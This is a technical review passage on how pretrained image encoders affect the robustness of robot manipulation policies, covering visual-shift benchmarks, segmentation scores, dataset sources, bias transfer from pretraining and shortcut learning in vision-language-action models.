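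Four of the encoders came from work on robot control: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. The smaller MVP is an early version trained on about 700,000 images, and the larger one was trained on 4.5 million frames that included Ego4D and ImageNet. The other eleven were general image encoders, including DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, MoCo v3 and several networks trained on ImageNet labels.

In the training scenes, R3M and VIP clearly outperformed the standard encoders. Under visual shift, the best of the four encoders designed for control ranked seventh out of 15. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did better than R3M and MVP in both simulators. The smaller MVP's average success rate fell especially sharply, from 39.9% to 6.6%, or 17% of its original value.

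DINO's vision transformer beat R3M, VIP and MVP under every type of shift except distractor objects in Meta-World. Burns and colleagues attribute this exception to averaging over one, three and nine added objects, which favours policies with high initial success. As they added more objects, success rates fell less for several self-supervised vision transformers than for R3M and VIP. Here too, encoders rank differently by success under shift than by the drop in success from training.

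### Data, architecture or augmentation?

These results don't prove that human video makes features fragile, because the encoders differ in much more than their training images. R3M and VIP, for instance, are ResNets. In the study's three pairs of a ResNet and a vision transformer with similar size and the same training, the transformer was much more robust in two pairs and about equal in the third. Architecture may therefore explain part of the weakness of R3M and VIP.

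The encoders were also trained with different augmentation. MVP used none, and R3M and VIP used only random cropping. DINO and MoCo v3 learned from images with added blur and altered colours, which discourage a network from relying on exact colours. Burns and colleagues concluded that augmentation mattered more than whether the encoder learned from labels. A network trained with labels on Stylized ImageNet, where artificial textures replace the natural ones, also did well under shift. This fits the result of Hansen and colleagues, whose most robust frozen encoder was pretrained with colour jitter.

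The study included a masked autoencoder trained on ImageNet with the same architecture and objective as the smaller MVP, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the training images. The ImageNet model did well under shift in Meta-World and less well in the kitchen simulator. The smaller MVP averaged 6.6% over both simulators, so it can't have exceeded about 13% in either. ImageNet probably produced more robust features here, though it also supplied nearly twice as many images.

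More data didn't guarantee robustness either. DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO both in training and under shift, despite learning from about a hundred times as many images. Burns and colleagues used a small version of DINOv2 trained to imitate a much larger one. Still, DINOv2's good record in world models may not carry over to imitation learning.

### The segmentation score as a predictor

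If neither the amount of data nor its resemblance to the robot's view identifies a robust encoder, some other property might. Burns and colleagues compared success under shift with four candidates:

- Success in the training scene.
- ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier on the frozen features.
- Shape bias, which is how often a classifier follows shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another.
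- The segmentation score, measured on photographs with known object outlines.

Among vision transformers, the segmentation score correlated strongly with success under shift, while ImageNet accuracy and shape bias did not. Success in training roughly predicted success under shift, with large exceptions such as the smaller MVP. Shape bias looked like a promising predictor for ResNets, but only three ResNets had the classifier needed to measure it.

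A plausible mechanism is that the summary token draws mostly on patches that belong to objects, so a new background changes it less. This corresponds to a lower background strength $e$ in the worked illustration. The encoders with the highest segmentation scores also kept the highest success as the number of added objects rose, even though this mechanism might be expected to fail when the distractor is itself an object.

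The evidence for the segmentation score is weaker than its prominence suggests. It comes from only ten vision transformers, several of them closely related, and nobody changed the score while holding everything else fixed. The four candidates also weren't compared on the same encoders, because Burns and colleagues had no ImageNet classifiers for three of the ten transformers and so calculated the correlations for ImageNet accuracy and shape bias from the other seven.

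All three missing transformers are masked autoencoders, including the smaller MVP. The segmentation score comes from the attention of the summary token. *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that masked autoencoding gives this token no training signal. A low score may therefore be partly a sign that an encoder is a masked autoencoder, and the correlation may partly reflect the gap between masked autoencoders and the other encoders. Computing the segmentation correlation on the same seven encoders would help settle this.

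Burns and colleagues also ran a small test on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver. They compared MoCo v3, which has a high segmentation score, with the larger MVP. After training on 50 demonstrations, the policy using MoCo v3 succeeded in four of ten trials and the one using MVP in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo v3 policy located it reliably but often chose a poor grasp.

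Two encoders are too few to establish a correlation, and if they were equally good, a gap of four successes to none would still occur about 9% of the time. The test scene changed both the screwdriver's position and the direction of the light, so the shift was not purely visual. The pretrained weights were also only a starting point for training, whereas the encoders in the simulated tests were frozen.

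### Does the score work elsewhere?

Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a similar segmentation score and manipulation success, but their tests included no visual shift. In Jones and colleagues' world-model experiments, segmentation correlated with robustness, but ImageNet accuracy correlated with it at least as strongly.

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, tested the idea more widely, with nine encoders in several simulated environments. They measured segmentation differently, by training a small network on the frozen features to outline objects in simulator images. They also proposed a rival measure, state prediction, which is how well simple linear layers can recover the simulator's exact state from the frozen features. The score averages performance across all the quantities predicted,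 which are each object's position, orientation, size and material, the lighting, and the robot's joint angles and gripper position.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the success of policies trained on the same encoders. SimplerEnv is a simulator built to match real robot set-ups.

| Measure | Meta-World | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
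| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

With nine encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual threshold. The correlation for state prediction exceeds this in all four columns, though only just in two of them, while the correlation for segmentation exceeds it in none. Segmentation's correlation was highest in RoboCasa, a set of household scenes and the only environment that Dong and colleagues describe as having a significant shift between training and test. This mildly supports the claim by Burns and colleagues, which was about robustness and not success in general.

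State prediction is a better test of whether an encoder supports a task than of whether it is robust to visual changes such as new wallpaper. An encoder scores higher if its features capture lighting and materials, which are often distractors. A policy can still be robust if its head ignores these features, but the score doesn't measure whether it does.

No encoder was best in every environment. Encoders trained on ImageNet did well in Meta-World, which has cartoonish graphics, and the two DINO encoders did well in RoboCasa. R3M was strong in SimplerEnv. It learned from human video in Ego4D, so Dong and colleagues' explanation, that it was pretrained on real robot images, can't be right as stated. Still, the result suggests that video encoders can be a good choice when the test scene resembles the training scene.

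### The same number of images from different sources

A fairer test holds the method and the number of images constant and varies only their source. In *An Unbiased Look at Datasets for Visuo-Motor Pre-Training*, Dasari, Srirama and colleagues (2023) trained masked autoencoders on one million images from each of five sources, then fine-tuned each encoder by behaviour cloning on a real robot arm, using 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks. Two of the sources, Kinetics and 100 Days of Hands, consist of YouTube videos of people, with the second limited to hands at work. A third, RoboNet, contains recordings of robots pushing objects around in bins.

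| Pretraining images | Stack blocks | Pour almonds | Use a toaster | Real average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 72% | 50% | 10% | 44% | 69% |
| ImageNet | 68% | 44% | 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 100 Days of Hands | 55% | 19% | 40% | 38% | 67% |
| RoboNet | 76% | 13% | 0% | 30% | 65% |
| Ego4D | 64% | 19% | 0% | 28% | 74% |

RoboNet and Ego4D, the two sources that seem closest to the robot's own view, came last on the real robot. VC-1 and MVP, each trained on more than two million images, also did poorly there, with success rates of 33% and 25%. A policy with no pretraining never succeeded.

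Dasari and colleagues point to curation to explain why three of the sources performed better. ImageNet and the YouTube collections cover many distinct scenes and activities, while in Ego4D, frames from one video look alike and some everyday objects rarely appear. The choice between human video and photographs does not explain the difference, since two of the three better sources are human video. The same three sources also performed better when Dasari and colleagues replaced masked autoencoding with contrastive learning.

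The differences are noisy. Each real average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 13-point gap between ImageNet and Ego4D is only 1.3 times its standard error. When the sources are pooled, the gap between the three curated ones and the other two is about 12 points, nearly twice its standard error, so it is suggestive.

Results from mixing the sources support the same explanation. An encoder trained on 200,000 images from each of the five sources averaged 41%, and doubling the number of images from each source left the average unchanged. Adding a million more frames from 100 Days of Hands raised the average to 60%, the best result in the study. Adding a million from Ego4D, ImageNet or RoboNet instead lowered it slightly. Human video can therefore be very useful, but the choice of video matters more than the quantity.

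These experiments only partly tested robustness. In the pouring and toasting tasks, the robot had to handle objects that were not in the demonstrations. New cups differ in shape as well as appearance, so the change was not purely visual. Dasari and colleagues also did not deliberately change the background or lighting.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with frozen encoders, using 241,000 images each from ImageNet (single objects), COCO (busy scenes), CC12M (web images), and Ego4D (first-person video). They also varied the training method, and tested the encoders on 13 simulated manipulation tasks. DINO and the related iBOT did better than masked autoencoding, particularly when trained on ImageNet. All three methods did badly at manipulation when trained on busy scenes.

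Wen and colleagues argue that DINO and iBOT compare views of whole images, which works well only if an image contains one main object. Two crops of a messy kitchen may show entirely different things. Their method, SlotMIM, first groups the patches of an image into object-like regions, then trains the encoder to match the same region across two views. With SlotMIM, first-person video became good training data for manipulation, and results kept improving as the number of video frames grew, while DINO and iBOT got worse with more data.

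SlotMIM, trained on 241,000 images, beat MVP and VC-1, which were trained on more than a million. A qualified version of the hypothesis may therefore hold: video close to the robot's work is valuable once the training objective can separate the objects in it. But Wen and colleagues evaluated SlotMIM on six tasks, none of which tests a visual shift, so its robustness to distractors is unknown.

### Encoders trained on robot recordings

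Robot recordings should be the closest match, but we have very little evidence of how encoders trained mainly on them perform under a visual shift. The closest evidence comes from the RoboNet encoder of Dasari and colleagues. It had the highest success rate of the five encoders at stacking blocks, where only the positions changed between training and test. Its success rate fell to 13% with unfamiliar cups and bowls, compared with 44% for the ImageNet encoder, and it never completed the toaster task.

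One would expect this pattern from an encoder that had specialised in a narrow set of scenes. RoboNet has more than 13 million images, but they come from only four laboratories, and Dasari and colleagues had warned that such sterile settings might cause overfitting. The evidence is thin, however, because the lead in stacking is well within the error, and pouring differs from stacking in difficulty as well as in how novel its objects are. A stronger test would change only the wall or the lamp and use recordings from many more places.

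### Do rankings from simulation hold on real robots?

The results of Burns and colleagues come almost entirely from simulation, so they are useful only if simulators rank encoders correctly. The experiments of Dasari and colleagues give little evidence that they do. Ego4D was the best of the five sources in their simulated tasks but the worst on the real robot. Across all their encoders, simulated success explained only 32% of the variation in real success. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the policy head during training, usually helped on the real robot but frequently hurt in simulation.

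Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*. They tested R3M, CLIP, MVP and two sizes of VC-1 on three kinds of robot, and built simulated copies of the real tasks. For the four manipulation tasks, they trained one set of policies on real demonstrations and another on the same number of simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.895. When they instead used simulated scores from CortexBench, an existing collection of tasks, the correlation with real success was −0.475.

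The correlation of 0.895 overstates how well simulation ranks encoders. Each data point is one encoder on one task, so much of the correlation arises because some tasks are easier than others in both simulation and reality. Within individual tasks, the correlation calculated from the published success rates is between 0.66 and 0.79, with only five encoders per task. This is still useful and not far from what Dasari and colleagues found. Matched simulations can help in choosing an encoder, but a general benchmark may be misleading.

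Franka Kitchen and Meta-World are general benchmarks, and neither study added distractors. The Colosseum showed that simulated and real changes affect a policy similarly, but not that encoders rank the same under both. The seventh place for control encoders is therefore well supported for those simulators but tentative for real robots.

Silwal and colleagues also ran policies trained in simulation on real robots without further training, which is a severe visual shift. Every encoder failed completely at reaching for a position and picking up a bottle. Results were much better in a navigation task, where the robot had to find the place shown in a photograph using a policy trained by reinforcement learning in 800 simulated homes. In a real apartment outside the training set, the large VC-1 succeeded in nine of ten runs, the small VC-1 in six, MVP in five, R3M and CLIP in two each, and a network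 without pretraining in one.

This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. The large VC-1 and MVP have the same size and training objective, but VC-1's training images also include video of house interiors. Silwal and colleagues suggest that this added video is why VC-1 did better. However, the difference between nine successes and five could easily be chance, and the smaller VC-1, trained on the same images as the large one, was barely ahead of MVP.

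### Human video with hand movements

R3M, VIP and MVP are trained on video that has no record of the person's actions. Analysis by Misra et al. suggests that this could be a disadvantage, because recorded actions show which part of the scene a person controls.

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, used hand movements in place of recorded actions. Their encoder, CAIP, starts from the image-text encoder SigLIP 2. They trained it further on 32,041 hours of first-person human video and 88 hours of robot recordings. Each frame comes with the poses of 21 points on each hand over the next 64 time steps, about two seconds. A small network turns this movement into a vector $m_j$, while the image encoder and the written instruction together give a vector $v_i$ for the frame. For a batch of $B$ frames and movements, the training loss is

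$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i,j} \ln\big(1 + e^{-y_{ij} s_{ij}}\big), \qquad s_{ij} = t\, v_i \cdot m_j + b$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if movement $j$ followed frame $i$ and −1 otherwise, $s_{ij}$ measures how similar the two vectors are, and $t$ and $b$ are learned constants. The loss is small when each frame's vector is similar to that of its own movement and dissimilar to the others. After pretraining, Sharma and colleagues discard the movement network.

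A passer-by in the background does not help match a frame with a hand movement, so an encoder trained with this loss should be less likely to represent one. The encoder can still learn shortcuts from scenery, because a sink in view, for example, makes washing movements more likely.

Sharma and colleagues compared frozen encoders on a real robot with two five-fingered hands. They trained a separate policy for each of six tasks, usually on 200 demonstrations. In the unchanged scene, CAIP averaged 76%, and the next best encoder, a larger version of SigLIP 2, averaged 43%. DINOv2 and MVP both reached 42%, VC-1 27% and R3M 17%. Training on human video was not enough for good performance.

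The robustness tests were limited to three tasks (turning on a lamp, dispensing soap and folding shorts) and three encoders: CAIP, MVP and the image encoder of Qwen3.5, a vision-language model. The tests either placed a red book and a multicoloured toy tower among the task objects or changed the lighting. Retention, in brackets, is calculated from the reported averages.

| Encoder | Original scene | Two distractors | Extra lamp | Dimmed light |
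|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81% | 53% (65%) | 51% (63%) | 43% (53%) |
| MVP | 52% | 10% (19%) | 6% (11%) | 17% (33%) |
| Qwen3.5 encoder | 36% | 28% (79%) | 22% (62%) | 24% (67%) |

CAIP had the highest success in every condition, so it is the best choice for deployment. With distractors, Qwen3.5's encoder had the highest retention and the smallest absolute drop, about 8 points compared with 28 for CAIP and 42 for MVP. CAIP's pretraining made the policy much more capable than a general image-text encoder did, but not more robust as judged by retention. With distractors, MVP was the least robust by success, retention and absolute drop.

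The average retention slightly understates CAIP's robustness relative to the Qwen3.5 encoder's, because their original scores came from different mixes of tasks. Dispensing soap, the task on which CAIP lost the least to the distractors, supplied about two thirds of the Qwen3.5 encoder's original score but only about two fifths of CAIP's. On that task, CAIP fell from 100% to 85% and the Qwen3.5 encoder from 73% to 60%, retaining 85% and 83% of their original scores, respectively. On folding shorts, they retained 58% and 62%. The two encoders are practically equal on both tasks. Turning on the lamp is of little use for comparing them, since the Qwen3.5 encoder succeeded only once in 12 trials, with or without distractors.

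MVP's fragility is clearest in the soap task, which it had learned nearly as well as CAIP. Its score fell from 94% to 13% with distractors and to 8% with the extra lamp. MVP also did poorly in the simulated tests of Burns and colleagues. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including colours and shadows, which may be why its features change so much when the lighting does. The policy's input may also have contributed, as the policy received only a summary token from MVP but patch tokens from the other two encoders.

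Each percentage is the average score over 12 trials. The lamp task was scored as success or failure, but the soap and shorts tasks gave partial credit, in steps of a quarter, for intermediate stages such as completing the first fold, so their percentages are not strictly success rates. MVP's 13% with soap is 1.5 points out of 12, which could mean one complete success and two quarter-point trials, or six quarter-point trials and no complete successes. Over the three tasks, Qwen3.5's encoder lost 2.75 of a possible 36 points when distractors were added, so its retention could change considerably on a rerun. MVP lost more than 15 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

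Sharma and colleagues did not test SigLIP 2 or DINOv2 in the changed scenes. CAIP started from SigLIP 2, so without results for SigLIP 2 itself, the study can't show whether the hand movements added any robustness or whether CAIP's robustness came from SigLIP 2's training on images and captions.

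## Do encoders bring their own spurious features into a policy?

A policy that fails under new wallpaper may have inherited the weakness from its encoder or learned it from the demonstrations. Most comparisons between encoders can't separate the two causes, because the encoders differ in data, architecture and objective all at once. To attribute a spurious feature to an encoder, an experimenter has to keep the policy head and task data the same, change only the encoder, and find that the policy's dependence on the feature changes too. Holding the head fixed matters because the ranking of encoders changes with the learning method, as Hu and colleagues showed.

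Even a clean swap leaves some doubt, because an encoder can make a shortcut in the demonstrations easier to learn without containing any false association of its own, as it did by amplifying the shadow in the worked illustration. The strongest test is therefore to plant a known false association in the pretraining data. The experimenter trains two copies of one encoder, one on images that contain the association and one on images that don't, and builds the same policy on each. Any consistent difference between the policies then comes from the planted association.

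Three explanations compete whenever a policy fails under a visual shift, and they predict different errors:

| Source of the failure | Expected error | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias from pretraining | A consistent error when the cue appears, even if the demonstrations never contained the cue | An encoder pretrained without the false association |
| Bias from the robot data | The action that went with the cue in the demonstrations | Demonstrations that break the pairing |
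| Domain mismatch | Errors of many kinds in unfamiliar-looking scenes | Training images that look more like the test scene |

Any of the three causes could lower success, so a drop alone doesn't show which one is responsible. For example, all three could explain why MVP's performance collapsed when a toy tower appeared among the task objects.

### Texture and backgrounds in ImageNet networks

The best evidence about biases in encoders comes from image recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then classified the pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50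 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came from the training images. The preference is easy to acquire from ImageNet because texture often indicates the label in ordinary photographs. A network that could only combine evidence from 9 × 9 pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

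This could plausibly cause trouble for a robot whose table gets a new covering, but the experiment does not demonstrate that. It measured a classifier's predictions, and a policy head may use the same features quite differently.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (not the group behind MVP) similarly studied backgrounds by separating them from objects in ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, such as dogs, vehicles and insects. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much a background misleads a network when the object is present, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class. Comparing results on these two sets of images controls for the damage done by cutting and pasting.

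A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet fell from 82.3% to 76.3% accuracy when the background became random. The same architecture trained only on images from the nine classes fell from 89.9% to 75.6%. The gap was less than half as large with broader training, which is some reassurance for anyone who uses a general encoder. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer labels or more images explained the difference and found no support for either. Despite these average accuracies, for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one background that made a standard network predict the background's class.

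### Has web-scale training fixed this?

CLIP learned from far more varied images than ImageNet contains, and it does well on many tests that expose weaknesses in ImageNet networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that those tests were too easy for CLIP because their designers had built them around those weaknesses. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 wildlife photographs showing each of 45 kinds of animal against a common and a less common background. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

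All the CLIP models they tested lost accuracy on the less common backgrounds. The size of the loss depended on the training data, as the models with matching architectures show:

| CLIP network | LAION-2B | DataComp-1B (filtered) | DFN-2B (filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 20.0 points | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 16.0 points | 9.4 points | 10.2 points |

Larger networks and better-filtered data were both associated with smaller drops in accuracy, while adding more web images did not reliably help. The larger network kept 89% of its accuracy with either filtered collection, compared with 81% with LAION-2B.

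Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet networks lost less accuracy than CLIP on these photographs. But they had kept only the animals on which one particular CLIP model lost more than five points between backgrounds, so the dataset is biased against CLIP by design, just as the older tests were biased against ImageNet networks. The ranking therefore depends on which model's mistakes the designers used to choose the images.

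Later work questions whether the background is responsible for the whole loss. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that masking out the background hardly changed the gap between the two sets of photographs for two large CLIP models trained on filtered data. The gaps stayed at around 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the difference to viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. Natural photographs are likely to have such confounds, since an animal in an unusual place may also be further away or facing another direction.

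Newer CLIP models therefore probably depend on backgrounds less than the raw losses suggest. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real members of a class from images that merely contain a cue associated with it. CLIP as a whole resisted such cues better than linear classifiers did, but it handled ambiguous words and text inside the image worse. Errors caused by text could matter for a robot that handles labelled packaging. All these results come from CLIP used as a classifier, so they provide little evidence about DINOv2 or about a policy that takes patch tokens as input.

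### Planting a bias and following it

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether a bias survives when an engineer removes the classifier and trains something new on the features, which none of the evidence above establishes. They trained one ResNet-18 on the original ImageNet photographs and another on a version with a yellow square added to some of the dog photographs and the labels unchanged. Then they froze both networks and trained a new final layer for each on other image collections, none of which contained the square.

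At test time they added the square to images that the new classifier had got right, and counted how often the answer became wrong:

$$\text{attack success rate} = P\big[C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $T$ adds the square, and $y$ is the correct label. A yellow square can make any network misclassify an image, so the evidence is the difference between the two encoders. The square hurt classification more with the biased encoder across the whole range of target datasets. The final layer had never been trained on a yellow square, so it could not have learned the association itself.

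Why doesn't training on the new task remove the bias? Salman and colleagues give a linear example in which a classifier with weights $w$ starts from its pretrained values. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_w(x, y) = \big(\sigma(w^\top x) - y\big)\,x$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Every update is a multiple of some training image, so training can't change the weights along a direction that no training image contains. Sensitivity to an absent cue stays exactly as it was. With a frozen encoder the route is a little different, because the final layer is new. The encoder presumably responds to the square with features it would otherwise produce for a dog, and the new layer has learned to use those features for something else.

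Increasing the number of photographs marked with the square made the original network more sensitive to it, but didn't consistently strengthen the transferred bias. Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by scattering squares evenly across all the classes of the new task. This removed the bias fully when they trained the whole network, but some remained when they froze the encoder. They had kept updating the batch-normalization statistics, as PIE-G does, so these updates don't reliably protect against an inherited bias.

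The same effect appeared with cues more natural than a yellow square. One network was pretrained on photographs in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats, then adapted to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures without people. It was still more likely to label a picture "dog" if the picture included a person. Another network was pretrained on faces that included four times as many old men as young men, and four times as many young women as old women. After its final layer was replaced and trained on a balanced set of faces, it still tended to classify men as older.

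Ordinary ImageNet networks have such biases even when nobody plants them. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and when Salman and colleagues laid a chain-link pattern over small pictures of animals and vehicles, the pretrained classifiers' predictions shifted heavily towards one class. Classifiers trained from scratch on the small pictures were unaffected. A robot working in front of a wire safety fence would be an obvious case in which to test for the same effect.

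### Can a new final layer remove the reliance?

A more hopeful account is that the encoder usually captures the right cue too, but the head gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on images in which the bird and background always matched. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. The same network reached 94% when every background was replaced with plain grey, almost as high as a network trained on balanced data. This suggests it had learned to recognise the birds, even though its predictions mostly followed the background.

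Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, replaces the final layer with one trained on a small set in which birds and backgrounds are balanced. A penalty encourages the new layer to use few features. On the standard version of the dataset, where 240 of the 4,795 training photographs break the pairing, the remedy raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The average fell because the background is a helpful cue in most of the pictures.

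This seems to contradict the finding that balanced data could not fully correct for a frozen encoder's spurious features. One difference is that Kirichenko and colleagues had first trained the whole network on the bird photographs, so its features had already adapted to the task. Their experiments with unmodified ImageNet features are closer to the situation in robotics and gave more mixed results. Retraining the final layer on objects with random backgrounds reduced reliance on backgrounds. Retraining it on Stylized-ImageNet raised the share of answers based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, only about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on those images, which raised the share to 81.4%.

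Whether a new head can help probably depends on whether the encoder represents the spurious cue separately from the object. If the bird and the lake activate separate features, the head can put less weight on the lake. But if a yellow square and a dog activate the same features, the head can't discount the square without also discounting the dog.

The head can also add a bias of its own. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with and without the cues that usually accompany each class. Training a linear ImageNet classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder made it significantly less robust than CLIP with its text prompts. Because the encoder was frozen, the loss came from the new layer and its training data. The models also tended to do poorly on the same classes (the average correlation between pairs was 0.69). Swapping one encoder for another may therefore reveal little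 if both have learned the same bias from similar images.

### Do robot data ever supply the balance?

Retraining the head works only with examples in which the task and the scene vary independently, and robot recordings seldom provide them. A laboratory typically records a few tasks in one room with one camera arrangement, and the large public collections combine recordings from many such laboratories.

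In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues (not the group behind KitchenShift) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest open pool of robot recordings. They compared the first image of each episode using DINOv2 and SigLIP features. Each robot dataset was far less varied than the datasets used to pretrain vision models, and the robot datasets barely overlapped with one another. A policy can therefore use the background to identify the laboratory, and use the laboratory to predict the likely task.

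They capture this with a simple model of two equally large collections. Let $u$ be the factors that determine the right action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and $v$ the irrelevant ones, such as the camera angle. Within each collection $u$ and $v$ are independent. If the collections share no values of either, the normalised mutual information between $u$ and $v$, which runs from 0 for independent to 1 for fully dependent, is

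$$\bar I(u, v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy of $u$ and of $v$ inside both collections, in bits. With one task and one camera angle per collection, $C = 0$ and the dependence is complete. With four equally common tasks and four camera angles in each, $C = 8$ and the value falls to 0.33.

That fall slightly overstates the improvement. The unnormalised mutual information is one bit in both cases, because the camera angle still identifies the collection perfectly. More variety within each collection makes the shortcut less informative about the exact task, but only overlap between the collections can break it. In Xing and colleagues' second result, which concerns overlap, the upper bound on the dependence reaches zero when the collections share everything.

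Their real-robot experiment shows that a little overlap can have a large effect. They fine-tuned π0, which already had extensive robot pretraining, on two objects, each recorded from its own camera position. Then they asked the robot for one object while using the camera position paired with the other. The shortcut degree measures how strongly the robot tends to carry out the task that matches the camera position instead of the one requested.

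| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera position each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object from both positions | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Recording a third object from both sides was enough to make the camera position a poor guide to the task, so nobody had to record the original two objects that way. The wrong kind of variety can have the opposite effect. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and a small vision-language-action model's success under swapped pairings fell to zero.

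Most of this failure comes from the robot data. Changing only the demonstrations, with the same pretrained model, removed the shortcut, and a policy trained from scratch in simulation learned the same kind of shortcut. Domain mismatch may account for some of the remaining failures, since an object looks different from a new angle, but it wouldn't make a robot reach so consistently for the wrong object.

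### Does the backbone change the tendency?

Even when the shortcut comes from the robot data, the pretrained network may affect whether the policy relies on it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several vision-language-action models on the same deliberately confounded data. In one simulated task, a robot had to place a cube on the left or the right, as instructed. The background was brown in every left-hand demonstration and white in every right-hand one. In another setup, based on the LIBERO simulator, each of two tasks had its own camera angle.

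The tests swapped the pairings of task and visual cue. Gerigk and colleagues recorded how often the robot did the task it was told to do and how often it attempted the task that matched the visual cue. They call the second measure the shortcut rate. The table gives averages over three seeds, and its LIBERO results are for the largest difference in camera angle.

| Model | Shortcut rate, camera | Success, camera | Shortcut rate, background | Success, background |
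|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA without action pretraining | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the tendency to take shortcuts is affected by both the backbone, which is the pretrained vision-language model inside each system, and earlier training on robot actions. The evidence is clearer for the action training. With the same backbone, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate on the background test of 0% with action training and 100% without it.

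The evidence on the backbone is less clear. Replacing SmolVLA's backbone probably also loses the benefit of its action pretraining, so the older backbone should be compared with the second row, not the first. Those two models score the same on the background test. They differ by 28 points on the camera test, but each figure has a standard deviation of more than 25 points across three seeds. Gerigk and colleagues also put two larger backbones, PaliGemma and Qwen2.5-VL, into SmolVLA's architecture. Both often took the shortcut, PaliGemma most often, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the backbones they tested. The choice of backbone therefore seems to matter, but it is uncertain how much.

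This doesn't show that the backbones brought spurious features with them. Pretraining had not taught any of them to associate brown with left, and they differ in their language models and overall size as well as their image encoders. Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at individual layers of three models, and found that the image pushed all three towards the shortcut in the early layers. The models differed mainly in whether the instruction corrected this later. This suggests that whether a model takes the shortcut depends at least as much on how it uses language as on what its image encoder represents.

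The design also rules out the simplest form of domain mismatch, because both backgrounds and both instructions had appeared in training and only their combination was new. SmolVLA never followed the background, yet it succeeded in only 5% of the swapped trials, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. A policy with a low shortcut rate can therefore still fail almost completely, perhaps because the conflict between cue and instruction keeps it from doing either task properly.

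Unfamiliar images can't be the main reason for the failures on the swapped trials, since a change in training prevented most of them. Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and trained the visual pathway to make that classifier fail. SmolVLA's success on the swapped trials rose to 86%. A new linear classifier could still identify the task from the image features afterwards, so the policy had become robust without losing the information about the cue.

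### The same backbone with a different objective

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, suggest that pretrained backbones may preserve visual details irrelevant to control, which the policy can then use as shortcuts. Their experiments don't test this, because they vary the training objective and never the backbone.

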